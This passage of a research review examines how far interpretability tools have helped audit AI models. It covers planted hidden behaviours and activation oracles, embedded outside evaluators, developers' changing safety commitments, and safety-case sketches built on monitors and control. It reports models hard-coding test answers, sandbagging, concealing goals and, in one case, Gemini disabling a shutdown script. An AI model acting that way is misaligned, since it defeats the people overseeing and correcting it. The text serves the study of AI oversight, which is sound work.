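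Prefilling worked best in all three settings. The auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model finish the sentence. Two white-box tools, the SAE and the logit lens, also helped, though less. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the words they make most likely.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They gave each copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in some copies with documents describing it and in others with conversations demonstrating it, then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The four combinations for each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

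The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each combination of model and tool set.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best set-ups were all black-box, and in each of them another language model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the agent to use:

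- having the model continue plain text with no chat format (58.0%)
- having it write the user's messages instead of its own (53.2%)
- prefilling (51.6%)

When the agent had to write its own prompts, none of these techniques did better than chat.

The white-box results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model under audit.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | White-box tools, on average | Text completion with varied prompts |
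|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points below chat | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | About the same as chat (34%) | Modest gain over chat |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points below chat | At most 2.1 points above chat |

White-box tools clearly helped only on the easiest models. Steering a model towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on them.

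SAEs did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI governance. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with either prefilling or text completion and varied prompts, so the SAE would have been decisive only for an auditor limited to chat. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

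A more capable auditor might get more out of the same white-box tools. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE features correctly indicated the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that as agents improve, they will depend less on how a tool presents its results, and much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

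### Asking a model about another model's activations

Activation oracles, the question-answering verbalizers that Anthropic tried on Opus 4.6, are meant to spare the auditor the work of interpreting long lists of features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each one from a copy of the model they wanted to examine. The question put to the oracle includes placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation *v* from the model under audit, rescale it to the length of the oracle's own activation *h*, and add the two:

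*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes. The researchers trained it on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. They never trained it on activations from a model with a secret.

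The researchers then tried the method on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. It identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best white-box method on all four auditing tasks and the best method of any kind on three. This is the strongest published result for reading activations in an audit. The method also needed little tuning, since the researchers just asked a question.

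Auditors would find it hard to rely on those answers, though. The oracle was not trained to express doubt, so it often answers even when its confidence is low. An auditor who doesn't already know the secret word would struggle to tell the 21% of answers that are right from the 79% that are wrong. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people and asked the oracles for details such as a person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time.

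According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an activation oracle can do well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. In such cases, an auditor with the transcript would learn as much by reading it.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. Its system finds surprising behaviour in language models, then edits the prompts to learn what causes it. Agents with activation-reading tools predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This result is more relevant to everyday debugging than the results on planted secrets, but less relevant to a model that conceals a goal, because the transcript would then leave out what the auditor most needs to know.

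Tests with planted faults probably overstate how well white-box tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, easily read part of its internal representations, whereas a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Marks also co-authored all six of the later studies described here that have named authors. These studies come from a narrow circle of researchers, but they had more reason than most to hope white-box tools would do better, so the modest results are fairly credible.

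### What outside evaluators could see

Evaluators outside the companies could rarely use interpretability tools on commercial models. Cywiński and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that these evaluators generally had only black-box access to models before release. AISI's counts of how often Claude mentioned being tested, for example, came from the model's written output.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release isn't enough, for three reasons. Severe failures can happen earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And the model may know it is being tested. Apollo's own three-day test of GPT-6 Astra had ended without a firm conclusion about the model's alignment. Apollo might have learned more from a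 steered test like Anthropic's, but that would have required access to Astra's activations.

Outsiders have sometimes reviewed white-box evidence through a company's own reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year to October 2026, and the August report drew partly on white-box analysis. Checking a company's account of such results is a weaker test than running the tools oneself.

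METR also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, using OpenAI's records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Activations would have given the researchers more material without making it easier to interpret, much as SAE features did for the agent that missed the programming cheat.

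### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team this access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

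Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture may matter for white-box work. METR could perhaps use probes or SAEs that Anthropic has already built, but it would probably find it hard to build its own without knowing how the model's layers are arranged.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs approval to publish. Another evaluator, Faculty, is the AI business of Accenture. Accenture has commercial ties with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for its work. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties.

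OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), source code and training data, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could covertly work against the company and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
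- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Its access includes sampling from checkpoints, which lets it see what they write but not necessarily their activations.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
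- Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, will analyse the internals of models during training.

Only Goodfire's task is defined by access to a model's internals, and it is also the least like an audit. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, that this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He is probably right. Goodfire may well change how OpenAI trains a model, but it is less likely to give the public an independent judgment of one.

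Critics say the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement to have a substantive conversation with staff outside an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

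Apollo plans two public reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and the other on testing, internal use and whether monitors would detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

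## Have developers kept commitments that depended on interpretability?

Developers have made only a handful of public commitments that depend on interpretability, and they have changed or dropped most of them. OpenAI disbanded the team behind one. Anthropic rewrote the policy containing two others, and it retired another less than three weeks after the deadline without saying whether it had met the commitment. The best-known target, for 2027, is not yet due. No developer has suffered a visible penalty for missing a commitment.

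### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei set the most ambitious target in April 2025, writing in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training, and scan it again to see if the training was working.

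Amodei argued that testing a model from the outside is least reliable for detecting deception, because a deceptive model would try to pass the tests. He compared such testing to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that he would bet strongly on a reliable scan for very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. This is compatible with the 2027 goal if that goal is an earlier and cruder stage, but he did not say how the stages differ. He also did not say how anyone would measure "most model problems". A company can count the problems it knows about, but not the ones it has missed, which matter most here.

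Tests with planted faults avoid this problem, and Amodei cited one in which several teams found a model's hidden objective, some using interpretability tools. Larger comparisons since then, such as the one by Sheshadri and colleagues, have been less encouraging about white-box tools, and Anthropic's 24-hour review missed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. Anthropic may have better tools than it has published, and "by 2027" could mean the end of that year, but on the public evidence Anthropic looks unlikely to meet the target.

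Amodei attached no consequence to missing the goal, and he did not promise that Anthropic would hold back a model it could not scan. He expected AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Yet his remedies were more research, light disclosure rules, and export controls on chips, which he thought might give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability.

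### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI had made a larger promise in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher and check that it was trustworthy, partly by using automated interpretability to search the model's internals for problems.

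The programme lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its work into other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised fifth.

This doesn't show that interpretability failed as a check, because the team broke up long before it had an automated researcher to examine. OpenAI kept doing interpretability research, and in June 2024 it published an SAE that extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. But the four-year goal no longer had a team or a budget, and the company's only penalty was bad publicity.

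### The changing wording of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Over that time, interpretability has become an explicit part of the policy, but the commitments related to it have loosened.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safety measures at each level. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not meet the measures for the level it had reached. It also warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs to provide "affirmative evidence of a model's safety", which it said was generally not possible at the time. Interpretability was an obvious candidate for such a breakthrough, and if it proved necessary but did not mature in time, Anthropic would have had to pause or delay.

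The requirement was more specific by May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required an "affirmative case" if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would include evidence on alignment, but the policy did not specify how to obtain it, so Anthropic could have used white-box analysis or relied entirely on behavioural tests and monitoring.

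Anthropic never had to make this case. It announced on its policy page on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It instead published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

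Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect and made the pledge to pause conditional. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It remains free to pause in other circumstances.

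GovAI, which studies AI governance, is cautiously favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company can always produce a safety argument that convinces itself. Both points are fair. For interpretability, the new policy removed the clearest way that a lack of good evidence about a model's goals could have forced Anthropic to stop.

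In version 3.4, the steps Anthropic plans for models that could automate its own research do include alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". Anthropic will consider the threshold for such models crossed when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI doubles the pace of progress.

Anthropic calls its activation verbalizer non-mechanistic, so a literal reading of "mechanistic" in the policy would exclude the verbalizer analysis in the Opus 5 system card. Anthropic probably does not intend so strict a reading, and it has not defined "meaningfully" either.

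### The goal Anthropic retired

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026. The company describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its progress openly. One goal concerned interpretability, and its wording is in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of targets it has completed or changed.

Anthropic set the goal on 19 February, with a deadline of 1 October. It was part of a broader aim of ensuring that Claude follows its constitution, the document describing the character and principles Anthropic wants it to have. Alignment assessments would use interpretability alongside other methods, and Anthropic would aim for interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also planned to test its assessment methods, probably on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

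Anthropic was highly confident that it would meet the parts of its commitment that did not involve interpretability and moderately confident about the parts that did. It warned that analysing a new model's internals might take longer than the time available before release. Its later reliance on an early version of Opus 5 suggests that this worry was reasonable.

Anthropic (2026) retired the goal in a 19 October update to the Roadmap. It wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. Those claims are accurate, but they concern how often Anthropic uses the methods, while the goal was about whether the methods reveal anything that behavioural tests do not.

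Anthropic answered that kind of question for another part of the same goal. It ran a special review of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, found that the review caught nothing its existing checks had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It also gave specific results for a separate goal, on finding jailbreaks. Its automated system attacked three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions on each, and matched or beat the best attempt by outside bug bounty participants in all 24 cases. A similar report on interpretability would list the problems that white-box methods found and behavioural tests missed.

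Outsiders can judge only roughly whether Anthropic met its goal, but it probably did in part. The steered tests and the verbalizer both produced evidence that behavioural tests had not, though it is hard to say how much they added because of problems with the steering controls and the use of already flagged transcripts. The only shortfall Anthropic admitted was that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended.

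Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss changes to the Roadmap, and any failure to meet its goals, in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. The last came out in August 2026, so the next is due by February 2027. Anthropic has said it will try not to lower a goal simply because it could not achieve it. On the day it retired this goal, it added dated goals for security and for policy proposals, but none for alignment. It said it was still considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

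Retiring the goal also weakened the policy's line on interpretability. Anthropic states in version 3.4 that its list of planned steps only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and the Roadmap no longer contains a dated goal that corresponds to this line. Anthropic still expects to carry out systematic alignment audits by the time its models can automate research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027, but it does not mention interpretability in that forecast.

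| Commitment | Made | Due | Status in November 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: learn to control superhuman AI, with automated interpretability as one check | July 2023 | July 2027 | Dropped in May 2024 | None beyond criticism |
| Anthropic: pause if safety measures lag; higher levels may need "affirmative evidence" of safety | September 2023 | On reaching each level | Changed in February 2026 | None; the pledge now applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead |
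| Anthropic: an "affirmative case" on misalignment, including "evidence on AI alignment" | In force by May 2025 | When a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Never triggered, by Anthropic's judgment; replaced in February 2026 | None |
| Amodei: "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due; unlikely on public evidence | None stated |
| Amodei: scans of this kind as a likely "key part" of testing and deploying ASL-4 models | April 2025 | On reaching ASL-4 | A forecast; the 2026 policy rewrite largely replaced ASLs with safety arguments | None stated |
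| Anthropic: interpretability giving "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" | February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October; probably partly met | Discussion due in the next risk report |
| Anthropic: assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" | In force in July 2026 | When models can automate AI research | Not yet due | None stated |

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

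Google DeepMind has made no comparable promise. Its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, sets no dated target for interpretability and treats automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard against deception. So the company's mechanistic interpretability team broke no public commitment when it announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now works on whatever problems its researchers think most useful for making advanced AI safe, including many that need no access to a model's internals.

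Nanda and colleagues explain the decision in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both their own and other people's, and several technical obstacles had persisted. Networks spread concepts across layers as well as across neurons. SAEs and related methods reconstruct activations with a significant error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which makes the result harder to interpret. Modern models also produce long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, so there is far more computation to explain than in a single prediction.

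The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. For much of 2024 it worked on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what researchers could do with the more accurate SAEs. The team learned much more from trying SAEs on practical tasks, as in its comparison with plain probes. It now recommends choosing a test task early, starting with the methods that take the least effort, and looking for signs of success within about two weeks.

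Its example is an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like an AI resisting human control. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. They ended their investigation without examining its activations.

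The new approach also brought the team closer to a commercial product. The team read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, found some evaluation awareness and some odd expressions of frustration, and contributed to the model's safety report. Interpretability researchers have long hoped to influence this kind of work, but the team describes it as a study of transcripts.

Disappointing results from interpretability clearly contributed to this decision, so they count as used. The team also cites the arrival of models with more worrying behaviour to study, and says the best argument for the new approach is how useful it seems. Because the decision sent people to work on problems outside interpretability, it comes closer to passing Orgad and colleagues' test than the team's earlier move away from SAEs.

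The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not argue that it should stop. It says the approach might succeed with more time and investment, but that an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. It wants its own work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five in case advanced AI arrives early.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that researchers were still making progress, finding circuits that were simpler and more faithful to what the model computes. He also thought that understanding the mechanism matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. Amodei gave a similar reason for wanting a scan.

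Nanda's team gives some support to that worry. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching only models that openly write that they are about to lie, then fail against a model that hides its intentions. If the field always chooses the simplest method that works on today's models, its tools may stop working when a model becomes better at concealment. The team proposes to keep checking whether a test task still resembles the real problem, which helps only if somebody notices the difference in time.

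Some of Gao's evidence comes from small models that OpenAI trained to have very few connections, to make their circuits easy to read. Nanda's team sees no sign that such models will become cheap enough to compete with commercial ones. The team also holds work on very small models to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over to large ones.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic ran the steering study on Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagrees more mildly. He finds practical tasks useful for checking a project's results at the end, but not very helpful for guiding it. His team began the Sonnet study because they wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Many of the directions they tried stopped the model from mentioning tests without changing what it did, and a researcher working towards a fixed score might have settled for one of those.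 Nanda and colleagues accept that working without a fixed target suits Lindsey's team, which has good judgment and is among the first to study the internals of each new Claude model, but they doubt that most researchers are in that position.

The team's case is stronger for the next few years. The uses of interpretability that developers have documented so far relied on partial understanding and often on simple tools. The ambitious programme has yet to produce a result on a commercial model that a less resource-intensive method couldn't. Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome such a result from any method, however complicated.

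## Has interpretability shaped what developers accept as proof of safety?

Interpretability was a large part of the first plans developers published for proving an advanced model safe, but it has played only a small part in their safety arguments since. Anthropic treats interpretability findings as one kind of evidence among several. OpenAI began introducing written safety arguments for its largest training runs in autumn 2026, and these depend mainly on how it trains, confines and monitors its models.

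### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers took an interest in them. A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that a reactor will not release radiation in an earthquake, and breaks it into narrower claims until test results or inspection records can support each one. It must also explain why the evidence supports the claim, so that a sceptical reader can point to the exact step that fails.

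The easiest claim to support about a language model is that it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that this argument will stop working as models improve. A model that can plan strategically might deliberately underperform on tests, or behave well only because it recognises them, and more behavioural tests won't rule that out. Looking at activations seemed to offer another way to check, because a model with a hidden plan presumably has to represent the plan somewhere. Amodei expressed the same hope when he compared interpretability to an MRI scan.

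Anthropic sketched three safety arguments that a developer might use for a model at ASL-4, a level Anthropic had not yet defined. The first relies on mechanistic interpretability. The second, called AI control, relies on measures meant to stop a possibly hostile model from doing serious damage undetected. The third is that the training gave the model no reason to become hostile. Anthropic said that the sketches were not commitments and that none of them "fully succeeds".

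### The interpretability sketch, step by step

In Anthropic's scenario, the developer can't rule out that its model is able to sabotage the company's work, hide its abilities or motives during tests, or undermine the systems that check it. The developer therefore has to show that the model won't do these things undetected. It proceeds as follows:

1. It trains SAEs on every layer of the model and looks for features related to sabotage, such as deception or secret agendas. A weaker model labels the features, and researchers also look for those that activate when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave.
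2. Researchers sort these features by hand. Deception is of moderate concern. Intent to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern, and features for it should almost never activate in innocent use.
3. The developer monitors the features whenever the model runs. A high-concern feature ends the session. If that happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
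4. Researchers repeat the safety tests while steering features related to truth, to make the model act as if nobody is monitoring it. It should behave no worse than when they steer it to believe it is in a test.
5. The developer never uses the features in training, so the model has no reason to learn to avoid activating them.

The developer then has to show that the monitor works by building three model organisms with the most plausible kinds of hostile behaviour. The chosen features must activate every time these models misbehave and stay inactive in harmless situations, and disabling the features must stop the misbehaviour. Finally, a red team that knows the procedure tries to build a model that can get past it, and fails every time.

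To check for missing features, researchers also measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor and how many repetitions an SAE needs to learn a feature. They then train the SAE on enough of the model's data to learn the features behind any such backdoor. They reason that accidental misalignment should need more examples than a deliberately planted fault.

The most important premise is that if the model often reasoned towards something harmful, one of the chosen features would very probably activate. If that is false, a monitor that detects nothing is very little evidence of safety. The premise is weaker than the claim that researchers understand the model, because the features can be a reliable alarm without correctly describing how the model computes anything.

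### How far current methods support the premise

Some of the results from earlier sections bear directly on the sketch's assumptions.

| Assumption in the 2024 sketch | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alarming features rarely activate in innocent use | In Mythos Preview, a guilt feature activated over a valid workaround, and Claude had to discard clusters of harmless flags |
| The set of features has no important gaps | The SAE for Mythos Preview had no feature for awareness of a grader |
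| Features keep their meaning during post-training | In Mythos Preview, a feature's effect on behaviour often changed |
| Steering can convince a model that it is in real use | Opus 4.6 kept a fairly high rate of unspoken awareness of being tested |
| A blue team catches every planted fault | In the sandbagging game, the blue team classified two of five models correctly, though it did not use SAEs |
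| The developer never trains on the features | Anthropic says it followed this rule for Mythos Preview |

Only the last row supports the sketch, and it concerns the developer's discipline rather than the quality of the tools. Anthropic foresaw most of these problems. For example, it warned that a feature for harmful plans would activate when a model wrote about Voldemort, and that missing features would be hard to deal with. A larger SAE might capture some of the missing features. The validation step is harder to fix because researchers can test the alarm only on faults they planted, and misalignment might arise another way.

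Anthropic's steered tests also resemble a step in the sketch, though they don't use truth features. The sketch may not have prompted these tests, since Jack Lindsey's team began the first steering study out of curiosity.

### Can any method show that a model isn't deceptive?

Nanda thinks people should not expect proof of safety from interpretability or any other approach. In a July 2025 conversation with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the part they didn't understand, and that a new model might deceive in a way that left different traces from those in older ones.

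Nanda also warned that several explanations often fit the same result. In one well-known experiment, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to the tower that led to Rome. The edit could have replaced the stored fact or added a new association strong enough to override it. The second explanation seems to be right, because the edit could override other facts too. If somebody mentioned the Eiffel Tower to such a model and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it could answer Rome. Nanda recommends combining many imperfect safeguards and hoping that each covers some of the others' gaps.

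One reply is that a safety case doesn't need certainty. Anthropic's sketches aim ideally for a limit on the probability of catastrophe, and Nanda himself says a moderately reliable way to find deceptive models would be "incredibly helpful". Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its model has hidden hostile goals, and a scan would detect such goals with probability *d*. If the scan never gives false alarms, the probability of hostile goals after a clean result is

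*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If a model has a 5% chance of a fault (*p*) and the scan would detect that fault 80% of the time (*d*), both invented figures, a clean scan reduces the chance of a fault to about 1%. If *d* is only 20%, the chance is still about 4%. The practical disagreement is therefore about *d*. Developers can estimate it only with planted faults, and it might be close to zero for a model that had learned to evade the scan.

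The value of an extra layer also depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. If a transcript reader and an activation monitor each miss a tenth of cases, together they miss one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten if they miss the same ones. Anthropic's probe and text classifier tended to make different mistakes on jailbreaks. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for deception by the model itself.

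The control sketch avoids much of the problem by splitting the risk in two:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

It aims to make the second factor small enough that the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the first. But Anthropic says rigorous guarantees are very hard to get from a model's outputs alone, and a developer using this approach might have to delay a model without any real evidence that it was dangerous. The sketch also uses activations at one point, where researchers would train a probe to distinguish staged scenarios from real use to find out whether the model could tell them apart.

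Leo Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability is a good reason to continue the research. But it doesn't help a developer who has to decide this year whether a model is safe, and Nanda is right for that purpose.

### The weight of white-box evidence at Anthropic

Anthropic wrote its first full safety argument about misalignment in 2025 as a pilot exercise, before its policy required one. It said it had previously published only sketches of such arguments and knew of no other developer that had prepared a complete one. According to Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the exercise took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report on nine ways that Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman's team found that arguments based on capability, alignment or control alone were inadequate for Anthropic's existing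 models. Real deployments also had constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

White-box evidence plays a modest role in the later Risk Reports. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic gives three grounds for its claim that it would have noticed severe misalignment. One is the alignment assessment, which uses four kinds of evidence, including white-box analysis.

The changes in Anthropic's risk ratings give some indication of how much weight interpretability carries in the safety argument. In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models, and discussed the risk at length in a separate alignment risk update. The risk was higher probably because a more capable model, even a better-aligned one, can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Anthropic raised the rating to low over the summer because of what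 its models had done in cybersecurity evaluations.

Neither of Anthropic's published reasons for these ratings came from a model's activations, so the white-box evidence counts as used at most. Anthropic could probably have reached the same ratings without it, though it would have known less about whether its models were treating a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic also warned in April that without further progress its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic misaligned action in significantly more advanced systems.

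### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

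The technical parts of the guidelines are alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, people and AI agents should check the training data. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training on it could teach the model to evade monitoring. Anthropic has a similar reason for keeping SAE features out of training. OpenAI also wants developers to attack their own sandboxes repeatedly to find gaps.

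According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a staff member from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, training pauses automatically.

Neither account lists interpretability among the measures, nor does thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Thezvi calls the guidelines a good list to aspire to, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run, a measure that white-box evidence would make much stronger. If developers rely on what models write, recognition that a model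 doesn't put into writing won't count towards the threshold.

OpenAI uses activations in its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that classifiers were inspecting activations at every token and passing possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI was therefore further along with activation monitoring than its September remark about investigating it suggests.

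Those classifiers, however, do not monitor the training runs that the guidelines cover. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the four-layer system OpenAI set out on 29 October. Activation probes form the first layer, and a random 5% of the activity they clear still gets further review. Frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to a language model that reads the conversation, reasoning and tool use. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. In effect, OpenAI uses probes to save computation on other traffic.

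OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment" during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and security. It also tests models for monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's leaders then proposed making monitorability the industry's main criterion for crossing a first capability threshold.

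Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks every developer should be able to make:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
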